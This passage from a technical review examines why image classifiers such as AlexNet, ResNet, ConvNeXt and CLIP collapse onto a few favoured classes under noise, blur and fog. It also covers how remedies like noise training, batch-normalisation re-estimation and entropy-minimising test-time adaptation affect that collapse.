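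Horizontal stripes gave a different result. The share of striped images that exceeded the threshold was 60.5 percent for the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, 13.5 percent for the version first trained on a larger dataset, and 0.2 percent for the transformer. The ImageNet-only ConvNeXt was apparently responding to the pattern. Unfamiliarity does not explain the difference, because stripes are no more like a photograph than a grey square is.

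A network can have low confidence in this test without having reached its default. The threshold was 38 percent for a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, so a network that gave one class a probability of 30 percent for every noise image would pass, even though 30 percent is 300 times the default probability.

Networks are also less confident on damaged photographs. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with clean photographs of new subtypes of known classes. When both reduced accuracy by the same amount, the corruptions lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average and the new subtypes by 9.9.

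Under noise, however, confidence stays well above the 10 percent of the constant solution. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 and found that overconfidence was greatest for noise, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Accuracy can't be below zero, so average confidence was at least 38 percent. The best single check for mistakes under noise was to blur the image slightly and see whether the answer changed. The paper's explanation is that blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes probably depended on it. This is consistent with the favoured class being a response to evidence, but blurring could also make the object easier to recognise, so that a correct answer replaces a default one.

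### What each account predicts

| | Default account | Evidence account |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | shrinks, or the features approach one fixed point | may grow or shrink |
| Confidence | falls towards the class frequencies, unless the default class has a large lead | can stay high or rise again as the damage increases |
| Favoured class | the same for every kind of damage | depends on the damage and often resembles it |

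Blurred faces, single-colour images and the network that learned to abstain all fit the default account. Low contrast probably does too, because Murphy and colleagues' correction for a shared shift worked well there. Such a correction should work if the signal is weakened but still present beneath a large constant.

The idea that the favoured class is a response to evidence in the image fits the case of faces with impulse noise and the ConvNeXt's confidence about stripes. It also fits the Tübingen experiments, where per-image entropy fell again under strong uniform noise and the class ResNet-152 predicted most often changed with the type of damage.

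When ImageNet networks are given pure Gaussian noise, their small feature norms suggest that the favoured classes are a default answer, but many of those classes are textures, which suggests a response to evidence.

For noisy photographs with 1,000 classes, none of these studies reports norm, confidence and favoured class together. A direct test would split the lead of a favoured class $a$ over another class $c$ into two parts:

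$$z_a - z_c = (w_a - w_c) \cdot F + (b_a - b_c)$$

The second part is the same for every image. If the first part shrinks towards zero and the second favours $a$, the answer is a default. If the first part increasingly favours $a$ as the noise gets stronger, the features provide evidence for it. Constants in earlier layers also affect $F$, so researchers should run the same calculation on a plain grey image. A class that leads on the grey image, and also under blur and low contrast, is probably a default. If it leads only under noise, the default account explains little.

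## Can the collapse be removed?

Some remedies make a network predict a wider range of classes again, and how they work gives clues about what caused the collapse. Training on noisy images and re-estimating the statistics in batch normalisation both make the predictions more varied and more accurate. Drawing predictions at random from softened probabilities also makes them more varied, but less accurate.

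### Training on the degradation

For a 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on degraded photographs. Each network had one output for each of 16 everyday categories, so the researchers did not have to add up the probabilities of many classes. Some networks were trained on a single kind of damage, such as uniform noise, and others on many kinds, with the strength varying from image to image. The researchers gave images from rarer categories more weight in the loss because ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of bottles.

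The networks beat people by a large margin on the kind of damage they were trained on. The entropy of their responses also stayed close to the maximum of 4 bits, even at noise levels where their accuracy was low. A network can therefore spread its answers across the classes even when it lacks the information to recognise most objects.

The training loss helps to explain why. If $L$ is the average loss, $b_c$ the constant for category $c$ and $q_c$ the category's share of the training images (after weighting), then

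$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_{i,c} - q_c$$

Training stops changing $b_c$ when the average probability the network gives category $c$ equals that category's share of the training images. If those images are all clean, the average doesn't include noisy ones, so the network could give "bottle" an average probability of 90 percent under noise without increasing the training loss.

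Now suppose that every training image has heavy noise and the 16 categories have equal weight. If "bottle" led in every image, its average probability would be higher than that of any other category. But training pushes all 16 averages towards 1/16, so "bottle" can't lead everywhere unless its lead is practically zero. A faint outline might give "boat" 9 percent in one image and "clock" 9 percent in another, and the answers would vary even though most of them were wrong. (The actual networks trained on a mixture of noise levels, so the condition applied to the average over all levels, not to each one.)

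This is good evidence that missing information alone does not force a collapse, but weaker evidence about what caused it, because retraining can change every weight. The network may have stopped treating noise as evidence for a class, or it may have lost a default preference that was harmless on clean images.

### Noise that was not in the training set

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of noise still failed on another. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to people, but a network trained on either kind was close to chance on the other. Training on more kinds of damage hardly helped. Networks trained on eight conditions that did not include the test noise got only 11 to 14 percent of images right, compared with more than 70 percent for a network trained on the test noise.

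The study reports response distribution entropy only for the types of damage used in training, so it is unknown whether the answers collapsed under the noise left out of training. With an accuracy of 14 percent, a single category could still have received up to about 92 percent of the answers.

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found better transfer. They took a VGG-19 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained it further on images of objects from 16 categories in Gaussian noise. It then did better than ordinary networks on salt-and-pepper noise as well. They trained another version, which chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on Gaussian noise and on noise with coarser, cloud-like patterns. This version recognised vehicles in real photographs of bad weather better than a standard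 VGG-19 did.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The Tübingen networks started from random weights and trained on about a fifth of ImageNet, while the VGG-19 started with features that already worked on clean photographs. The studies also used different types of noise, one uniform and the other Gaussian. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but it is too strong to conclude that networks can't generalise from one type of noise to another.

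Jang and colleagues also found that a network trained at only one level of heavy noise lost accuracy on clean pictures. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy pictures avoided most of this loss. A VGG-19 trained on clean pictures and both kinds of noise recognised objects at higher noise levels than any of the 20 people in the experiment. By contrast, networks trained only on clean pictures had strongly favoured "hare", "cat" and "couch" under Gaussian noise.

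To find out where the improvement arose, the researchers compared each layer's responses to a clean picture and to the same picture with noise added. In the ordinary VGG-19, the two responses became less alike from layer to layer, so the network amplified the effect of the noise. In the noise-trained version, Gaussian noise affected later layers less than earlier ones. Training had hardly changed the weights of the first layer or the last two, and most of the change was in the layers between them.

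This suggests that noise training works mainly by changing the feature vector, not the weights that turn features into logits. That fits with a favoured class gaining from evidence in the features. But the comparison left out the constants $b_c$, so it could have missed a change in a default preference.

The noise-trained network may also have favoured some categories on pure noise. When Jang and colleagues estimated how much noise each of 800 pictures could tolerate, they left out pictures that the network got wrong without noise and pictures whose category it strongly favoured on pure noise. They dropped about 80 pictures for the noise-trained network and a similar number for the clean-trained one, but didn't report how many each rule excluded.

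### Learning the average of each class

Under extreme noise, a network may learn a very simple rule. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, derived this rule for very wide, fully connected networks. A centroid classifier averages all the training images of each class, pixel by pixel, and assigns a new image to the class whose average it most resembles. If $x_k$ is the value of pixel $k$ in the new image, $\bar{x}_k^c$ is the average of that pixel in class $c$, $\bar{x}_k$ is its average over all classes and $d$ is the number of pixels, then the score is

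$$s_c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k\,(\bar{x}_k^c - \bar{x}_k)$$

The rule works because of averaging. Suppose each training image is 10 percent picture and 90 percent random noise. In the average of 400 such images, anything the pictures have in common keeps its strength of 0.1. The noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{400} = 20$, from 0.9 to 0.045, which makes it weaker than what the pictures share.

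The researchers tested the theory on three datasets of small greyscale images showing digits, clothes and Japanese characters. The formula matched real networks well when at least about 90 percent of each training image was noise. When 80 percent of the training pixels had random values, small networks still classified roughly 70 percent or more of the clean test images correctly.

Most of these tests used clean images, so they do not directly examine the collapse under noise. When the researchers also added noise to the test digits, accuracy was highest with training noise about as strong as the test noise. Training on very heavy noise is therefore not a general solution, even for digits.

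The centroid rule does not guarantee that predictions are spread evenly across classes either. Some noise remains in each class average, which adds a random term to each class's score, and this term matters more as the picture fades. A class whose average resembles most images would also have an advantage on every image. Tahmassebpur and colleagues measured accuracy but did not count how often each class was predicted.

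The rule probably explains little about noisy photographs. Images of the same digit are centred and similar in shape, so their average is recognisable. Teapots appear in many positions and against many backgrounds, so their average would be close to a blur. A network that recognises teapots in heavy noise must use something more flexible than a pixel average.

### Drawing answers from softened probabilities

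A simpler way to spread the predictions over more classes is to change how the class is chosen from the network's output, without changing the network. Geirhos and colleagues sampled each prediction from a ResNet-50's class probabilities instead of taking the most probable class. With sampling, raising the softmax temperature makes the predictions more varied.

Raising the temperature sharply reduced the network's accuracy. On images with uniform noise of width 0.1, once the entropy of its response distribution matched that of people, its accuracy on the 16 categories fell below 10 percent, not far above chance. People got 75 percent right.

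An invented example shows why this can't repair a collapse. Suppose that noise gives "bottle" a logit of 2 in every picture, the correct category gets 1.5, and the other 14 categories get 0:

| Method | Share of "bottle" answers | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability wins | 100% | 0% |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | 29% | 17% |
| Random draw, temperature 5 | 9% | 8% |
| Subtract 2 from "bottle", highest wins | 0% | 100% |

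The table covers only pictures that do not show a bottle. A higher temperature shrinks the lead of "bottle", but it also shrinks the correct category's lead over the other 14 by the same factor. Subtracting the shared lead of "bottle" removes the error without shrinking the correct category's lead. Temperature would fail whether the lead of "bottle" came from the noise or from a default, so its failure is little evidence for either explanation.

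### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation can remove a shared shift inside the network. In 2020 several groups tried replacing its stored means and standard deviations with ones computed from the degraded images, leaving all the weights unchanged. This is a simple form of test-time adaptation, which means updating a model on unlabelled images while it is in use.

The procedure is short. The network processes a batch of images with the same kind of damage, and each normalisation layer calculates the mean and variance of its own input across the batch. With only a few images, these estimates are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mixed them with the stored values:

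$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the stored mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean from $n$ degraded images, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored value gets. The same formula applies to the variance.

On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50's average accuracy over all corruptions and severities rose from 39.2 to 48.6 percent with batches of eight images, and to 50.7 percent with the full set. Even a single image helped a little. All 25 network designs that Schneider and colleagues tested improved. Benz, Zhang and colleagues reached 48.7 percent with a ResNet-50 in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020).

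The images must therefore have contained usable information that the original network did not use. Schneider and colleagues also conclude that the features the network relies on are still present in the corrupted images. As a control, they shuffled the corruptions so that each batch contained many kinds and severities. The gain almost vanished, with the error falling only from 61.1 to 60.9 percent. Re-estimation helps when the images in a batch share a shift, but one set of averages can't correct many different shifts.

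In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) calculated the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches. This lost only a little of the benefit, so the statistics did not have to come from the images being classified. According to *Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022), statistics from images with impulse noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise, also help with Gaussian and shot noise. This fits Murphy and colleagues' finding that different kinds of noise produce similar shifts, even though the Tübingen networks could not transfer what they had learned from one kind to another.

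Re-estimation also made a ResNet-50 slightly less confident on ImageNet-C, although more of its answers were correct. Some of its earlier confidence presumably came from the shift, as one would expect if corruptions were supplying false evidence. However, this result is for all the corruptions combined, not for noise alone.

### Does re-estimation spread the answers?

Higher accuracy on a balanced test set usually means more varied predictions, but it does not guarantee them. Neither of the two larger ImageNet-C studies counts the predictions in each class. *DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023) does, for CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise. The test set has 100 images in each of 100 classes, so a perfect classifier would predict each class 100 times.

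| Images and statistics | Most common minus least common answer | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, stored | 46 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise, stored | 956 | 158.3 |
| Gaussian noise, re-estimated | about 122 | 18.4 |

With the stored statistics, the most frequently predicted class received about a tenth of all answers, roughly ten times its share. This collapse was much milder than AlexNet's, where 92 percent of answers were "bottle". Re-estimating the statistics removed most of the collapse and raised accuracy from 27 to 58 percent. The higher accuracy alone did not guarantee more varied answers, because a network with 58 percent accuracy could still give the same answer for up to 4,300 of the 10,000 images.

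This is the most direct evidence that much of a collapse can come from outdated statistics, at least in a network with batch normalisation and very small images. (The benefit is easy to undo: when the researchers went on to adjust weights to make the network more certain, the gap between the most and least common answers grew again, to about 270.)

Recomputing the normalization statistics would spread the answers whether the favoured class had been a default or a response to evidence, so the improvement does not show which it was. Under noise, dividing by a larger standard deviation can deactivate units that the noise had activated, as in the earlier calculation. If damage makes the output fainter, dividing by a smaller standard deviation restores the signal relative to the network's constants. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking whether the standard deviations rise or fall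 in a network that collapses. Schneider and colleagues report how far the statistics moved, but their distance measure does not show the direction.

Re-estimation can also lower accuracy. If a batch consists mostly of dogs, the new mean includes whatever dogs have in common, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence for "dog". Zhao and colleagues tested re-estimation on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100. It raised average accuracy from 53.5 to 64.3 percent when batches were well mixed, but lowered it to 27.3 percent when images of the same class tended to arrive together. Keeping a running average over many batches brought the latter figure up to 63.5 percent.

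The method helps less when networks have very large training sets. Schneider and colleagues tested two versions of ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, that were first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. New statistics made almost no difference to the smaller version and made the larger one slightly worse. Nado and colleagues also found that the method hurt a network trained on 300 million additional images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many images like the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics would work better than statistics from a small new batch.

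## Do newer models collapse too?

CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images instead of ImageNet labels, collapses strongly under noise but much less under blur. In the clearest count so far, from *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025), one version of CLIP assigned 24 percent of very noisy photographs to just one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The evidence on other recent models is less direct.

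### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of numbers scaled to length 1. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

To classify photographs, researchers write a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and compute its text embedding $t_c$. If $F$ is the embedding of an image, the logit of class $c$ is

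$$z_c = \frac{t_c \cdot F}{\tau}$$

Since both vectors have length 1, $t_c \cdot F$ is their cosine similarity. Adachi and colleagues used $\tau = 0.01$, so a class whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable.

This is the formula for an ordinary classifier, with text embeddings instead of trained weights and without the constants $b_c$. The number of training images per ImageNet class therefore can't have given CLIP a default answer. The features also can't shrink until the last layer's constants determine the prediction, because $F$ always has length 1. But CLIP could still have the kind of default that Huang and colleagues describe if degraded images all ended up near one point. It would then predict the class whose text embedding was closest to that point.

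### A quarter of the noisy images in one class

Adachi and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They ran it on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The table shows their entropies converted to bits.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Per-image entropy | Share of most common answer | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 1.1 bits | not given | 0.513 |
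| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 5.4 bits | 24.45% | 0.855 |
| Impulse noise | 6.1% | 5.4 bits | 23.96% | 0.853 |
| Shot noise | 7.9% | 5.3 bits | 18.89% | 0.839 |
| Snow | 27.8% | 3.0 bits | 7.01% | 0.686 |
| Glass blur | 11.8% | 3.9 bits | 6.42% | 0.735 |
| Elastic transformation | 13.4% | 3.3 bits | 5.85% | 0.706 |
| Motion blur | 19.1% | 3.3 bits | 5.77% | 0.722 |
| Frost | 27.3% | 2.7 bits | 5.59% | 0.655 |
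| Zoom blur | 17.7% | 3.2 bits | 5.09% | 0.715 |
| Low contrast | 17.9% | 4.7 bits | 3.88% | 0.744 |
| Fog | 34.4% | 2.4 bits | 2.86% | 0.665 |
| Defocus blur | 28.2% | 2.9 bits | 1.16% | 0.682 |
| Pixelation | 36.9% | 2.3 bits | 0.93% | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 36.8% | 2.4 bits | 0.84% | 0.630 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 1.5 bits | 0.73% | 0.601 |

Under Gaussian noise, CLIP predicted its favoured class roughly 12,200 times, about 245 times as often as the class appeared. At most 50 of these answers can have been right, and the rest made up about a quarter of all errors. AlexNet answered "bottle" 92 percent of the time, a larger share than CLIP's 24 percent, but with only 16 categories this was just 15 times what an even spread of answers would give. The entropy of CLIP's answers was at most 8.3 bits out of a possible 9.97, and could have been much lower depending on how the other 76 percent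 were distributed.

CLIP also became far less certain. Adachi and colleagues report that its mean per-image entropy rose from 0.748 to 3.773 nats, roughly the change from an even split between two classes to an even split among 43.

But greater uncertainty alone does not explain the collapse. CLIP had almost the same accuracy and entropy under snow as under defocus blur, yet its most common answer was six times as frequent under snow. It was also more uncertain under low contrast than under any of the four kinds of blur, but its answers were less concentrated than under three of them.

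Snow adds white streaks to the picture, which may lead CLIP to predict a class such as "snowplow". This is a guess, because the published shares don't include class names. Without the names, we also can't tell whether CLIP favours "window screen" or "chain mail" under noise.

### Noise and four kinds of blur

Defocus blur hardly made CLIP collapse. The most common answer made up 1.16 percent of its predictions, not far above the 0.73 percent for changed brightness, where CLIP still classified more than half the images correctly.

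The other three blurs had a clearer effect, with CLIP assigning 5 to 6.4 percent of images to one class, or 50 to 64 times the even share. These blurs also do more than remove fine detail. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels, motion blur smears the picture along a line, and zoom blur overlays copies at different magnifications. How much CLIP collapses therefore depends on the type of noise or blur.

Part of the difference may come from the strength of the damage. Accuracy was between 12 and 28 percent under the blurs, but 6 to 8 percent under the noises. Glass blur and shot noise are the closest pair in accuracy, about four points apart, and the share of the most common answer differs between them by a factor of three. A fairer test would strengthen the defocus blur until CLIP's accuracy fell to 6 percent and count the answers again.

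The training images may also matter. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images. They easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-2B. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION-400M, while their own new distortions were about 70 from it. Out-of-focus and heavily compressed photographs are common online, and CLIP's answers were not very concentrated on either. Photographs with strong independent noise in every pixel are presumably rarer. Motion blur fits this explanation less well, because it is also common online. Accuracy under noise was only 6 percent, so having a few similar images in a huge training set can't be enough.

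The noise result is more likely than the blur result to hold for other versions of CLIP. *SwordBench* reports that at severity 4, only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across different image networks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Tu and colleagues' test of 84 CLIP models, in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image network.

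### Embeddings that move closer together

According to Adachi and colleagues, noise moves many image embeddings into the region that belongs to a single class. To measure how close together the embeddings are, they used the uniformity loss, an average over pairs of images:

$$U = E\left[e^{-\lVert F_1 - F_2 \rVert^2}\right]$$

This measure equals 1 if all embeddings are identical and about 0.14 if every pair is perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. If all pairs were equally similar, the increase from 0.513 on clean images to 0.855 under Gaussian noise would mean that cosine similarity rose from 0.67 to 0.92.

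How far the answers collapse must depend on where the embeddings cluster, as well as how close together they are. The embeddings of low-contrast images were closer together than those of blurred images, yet CLIP's answers were spread more widely for low-contrast images than for images with glass, motion or zoom blur. If the embeddings cluster where many classes meet, small differences between images can still change the answer.

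Adachi and colleagues interpret a high uniformity loss as a sign of lost information, although they acknowledge that the loss does not measure meaning directly. Adding the same vector to every embedding would also raise the loss by making the embeddings more alike, but the differences between images would remain and a correction could recover them. Some information survives, because their method of adapting CLIP to the corrupted images raised average accuracy at severity 5 from 23.1 to 27.1 percent.

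Changing the text descriptions helped much less. Under Gaussian noise, averaging 80 phrasings raised accuracy only from 6.0 to 6.4 percent, and mentioning the corruption in the description made no difference. This suggests the problem lies in the image embeddings. However, adding the same words to every description probably moves all the text embeddings in similar directions, which would hardly change the ranking of the classes.

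*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) separates the spread of CLIP's image embeddings into two parts. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean embedding to the overall mean, and within-class variance is the average squared distance from each image's embedding to its class mean. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, both variances shrank as severity increased, for all 15 corruptions. Across 76 settings (15 corruptions at five severities, plus clean images), between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. This correlation does not prove that one causes the other, because between-class variance and accuracy both fall as damage increases.

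For embeddings of length 1 and equally common classes, the two variances add up to

$$1 - \lVert \bar{F} \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the average embedding. When the variances shrink, the average embedding must get longer, which means that the images have more of one direction in common. The finding is therefore another sign of a shared shift, like the one that Murphy and colleagues measured in ViT-Base.

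Bao and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a simplified model that has two equally common classes. An image's features have four parts: a class signal, irrelevant details such as the background, a shift that is the same for every image, and random noise. The last two grow with severity $s$. The model then scales the features to length 1, leaving out some steps of CLIP's real normalisation. With many images, the variances become

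$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{m}{m + d + s^2(q + r)} \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{d + s^2 r}{m + d + s^2(q + r)}$$

Here $m$, $d$, $q$ and $r$ are the squared lengths of the four parts, in the order given, at $s = 1$. Take $m = 1$, $d = 4$, $q = 10$ and $r = 1$ as an invented example:

| Severity $s$ | Between classes | Within classes | Shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
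| 2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

Without the shared shift ($q = 0$), within-class variance would grow with severity, because random noise moves images of the same class apart. So the shrinkage that Bao and colleagues observed requires a sizeable shift in this model.

But the model does not predict that the answers collapse to a few classes. The shift is separate from the class signal, so a classifier that used only the class signal would never make a mistake. For CLIP to predict one class for every image, that class's text embedding would also have to point slightly towards the shift. Its score advantage would then grow with severity while the class signal faded. Bao and colleagues measured variances, not how often CLIP predicted each class, so their results can't confirm that this happens.

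### Recent networks trained on ImageNet labels

Three networks with ordinary classification layers collapsed less than CLIP under the same noise. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, tested a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-V2 on ImageNet-C with all 1,000 classes. For each true class, they calculated the share of errors that went to its most common wrong answer. The table gives the average share at severity 5, with accuracy in brackets:

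| Network | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4% (16%) | 14.7% (12%) | 21.9% (58%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 18.2% (52%) | 18.4% (39%) | 57.6% (52%) |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 16.4% (46%) | 18.3% (28%) | too few errors |

These averages limit how large a collapse can be. If 13.4 percent of a class's errors typically go to its most common wrong answer, no single class can receive much more than 13.4 percent of all the answers. The limits for Gaussian noise are therefore about 13, 18 and 16 percent, compared with CLIP's 24 percent. The true figures are probably lower, because the most common wrong answer may differ between classes. For a terrier, it may be another terrier. For defocus blur, the limits are too loose to show whether these networks collapse more or less than CLIP.

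At low contrast, 57.6 percent of a class's errors by the vision transformer go to one answer, compared with only 18.2 percent under noise. Confusion between pairs of similar classes is unlikely to explain the higher figure, given how much lower it was under noise. It would make sense if the model mistook many classes for the same one. That would also fit Murphy and colleagues' result for another ViT-Base, where correcting for a shared shift greatly improved accuracy at low contrast.

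Caglar and colleagues conclude that there is no shared set of favourite classes. They picked the 50 classes that were wrongly predicted most often and 50 of the true classes those errors came from, and found that errors from the second group to the first made up only about 3.5 percent of all errors. But this check could easily miss a favourite. If every error went to one class, and the errors were spread evenly over the 1,000 true classes, 50 of those true classes would still account for only 5 percent of the errors.

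They also report that each class's errors were spread over the equivalent of 4 to 24 wrong answers, against about 46 in simulations with diffuse errors. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since a class with 24 errors can't have 46 different wrong answers. Caglar and colleagues have published the full tables of true and predicted classes, so other researchers could count the predictions for each class.

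They also compared 15 models, including CLIP and a larger vision transformer, with people on the 16 Tübingen categories. Every family of models made more one-sided mistakes than people did, such as calling many dogs bottles but few bottles dogs. Among pairs of categories with any imbalance, the average difference was 5.9 percentage points for the transformers and 2.2 for people. Some of that gap may come from sample size, because the models had about 77 trials per category and people about 308. The analysis also combined mild and severe damage and left out the most extreme collapses, where a model gave practically the same answer every time.

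### Larger training sets and chat models

In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, larger training sets improved accuracy on altered images more than newer designs did. Models trained on larger sets should therefore collapse only under stronger noise or blur, but the published scores do not measure this.

LAION-C, a later benchmark, uses six new distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid shapes, instead of noise or blur. Li and colleagues tested two chat models that accept images, and told them to choose one of 16 categories and to guess if unsure. GPT-4o was right 54.1 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 percent, compared with 47.0 percent for the average person and 67.5 percent for the best vision model. Both chat models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. The results include accuracy but not how often each model gave each answer.

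The chat models' explanations hint at what misled them. In a few published examples, GPT-4o described a primate in distorted pictures of a fish, a snake and a bottle, but a handful of selected cases can't show that it favours one class. When small patches of other photographs covered the image, the wrong answers typically matched what the patches showed, because the patches themselves supplied evidence for those answers.

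## What goes wrong when a system relies on collapsed predictions?

Collapsed predictions can do further harm when they are reused. Some systems keep training a network on its own predictions while it is in use, and some engineers use the predictions to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images. Both rely on confident predictions being probably correct, but a collapsed network can confidently misclassify thousands of images into the same few classes.

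### Training a network to be more certain

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics leaves the weights unchanged. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) noticed in *TENT* that predictions with low per-image entropy were more often right on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. Their method, Tent, therefore also changes the network itself to lower this entropy on the test images. This technique, called entropy minimisation, needs no labels.

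For each batch of images, Tent re-estimates the normalisation statistics and records the network's predictions. It then slightly adjusts the scale and the constant in each normalisation layer to reduce the average per-image entropy of those predictions. The scales and constants make up less than 1 percent of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

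On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 reached 56.0 percent accuracy with Tent, compared with 50.1 percent with re-estimated statistics alone. But when Wang and colleagues applied Tent to a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 28.7 to 20.2 percent.

Tent adapts a network by minimizing the average entropy of its predictions over a batch of images. For a single image, the easiest way to reach zero entropy is to give all the probability to whichever class already leads. Tent is designed to avoid this by adjusting only parameters that all the images in a batch share. However, the average entropy is also zero if the network gives every image in the batch the same class with a probability of 1, so a complete collapse fully minimizes Tent's objective.

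### How a small lead grows

A simplified case with two classes shows how this can happen. Let $d$ be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2, and $p$ the probability of class 1. With entropy measured in natural units,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial d} = -\,d\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes $d$ away from zero, in favour of the class that already leads, with a pull of $d\,p\,(1-p)$. If the update can change only one constant, added to $d$ in every image, that constant moves in the direction of the average pull.

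Now let half of the images show each class, and let noise give class 1 a lead of 0.5 in all of them. The table compares weak and strong evidence from the object itself:

| Evidence from the object | Pull from class 1 images | Pull from class 2 images | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.224 ($d = 1.5$) | −0.118 ($d = -0.5$) | +0.053 |
| 3 | +0.100 ($d = 3.5$) | −0.175 ($d = -2.5$) | −0.038 |

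In the top row, the shared lead of class 1 grows. Once it exceeds 1, the network also assigns class 2 images to class 1, so those images start increasing the lead and nothing opposes the collapse. In the bottom row, the lead shrinks. Predictions for the class 1 images are already almost certain and have little entropy left to remove, so the less certain class 2 images have a stronger effect and reduce the lead. The same update can therefore shrink or increase a shared lead, depending on how much evidence for the real objects remains.

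With more than two classes, the update raises the logit of every class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. This threshold is only 2.3 percent for an image with the average entropy that Adachi and colleagues measured for CLIP under Gaussian noise. The update can therefore raise a favoured class's logit even on images where that class is not yet the top prediction. Real updates change many layers at once, so these calculations are only approximate.

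### Why Tent first helps and then fails

Tent can improve accuracy even without initially correct predictions to reinforce. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 3. They removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, about 45 percent of the set, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses.

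To find another explanation, they ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on many sets of corrupted images and tracked the feature vectors of 16 groups of classes. In more than 98 percent of cases, the vectors formed tighter clusters, whether accuracy was rising or falling. At first the clusters stayed close to the average feature vectors of clean images, but later they drifted away, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79).

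Wrong answers can be useful at first because a noisy teapot that the network mistakes for a vase may still have a feature vector near those of other teapots. Tightening the whole group can then move the noisy teapot to the correct side of the boundary. But the distances between feature vectors do not show whether the answers end up in one class when the method fails.

### Skewed answers before and after

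Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, counted the answers. They used a version of ResNet-50 that normalises each image separately, so there were no stored statistics to re-estimate. One copy, trained on lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at one hospital, sorted tissue images from other hospitals into normal and tumour. Another classified ImageNet-C images into the 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of answers in one class before and after entropy minimisation:

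| Test images | Class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

After the updates, a mild skew at hospital 4 shrank, while the severe skews at hospital 5 and under fog became almost total. Under moderate noise, still no class had more than 0.3 percent of the answers. According to Nielen and colleagues, a change in the images makes the clusters of different classes merge across a fixed boundary, and entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster. At hospital 5, more than half of tumour images had already crossed to the "normal" side.

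Fog is also one of the few degradations for which a study using all 1,000 classes names the favoured class, "geyser". Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes pictures look like geysers, whose photographs are full of steam. If so, the classifier is responding to evidence in the image rather than falling back on a default, but they did not test this.

Other researchers had blamed the collapse on a few images that cause unusually large updates. Nielen and colleagues ranked the images by the size of the update each would cause at the start of adaptation, then adapted the network on images from different parts of the ranking. Leaving out the top-ranked images did not prevent the collapse.

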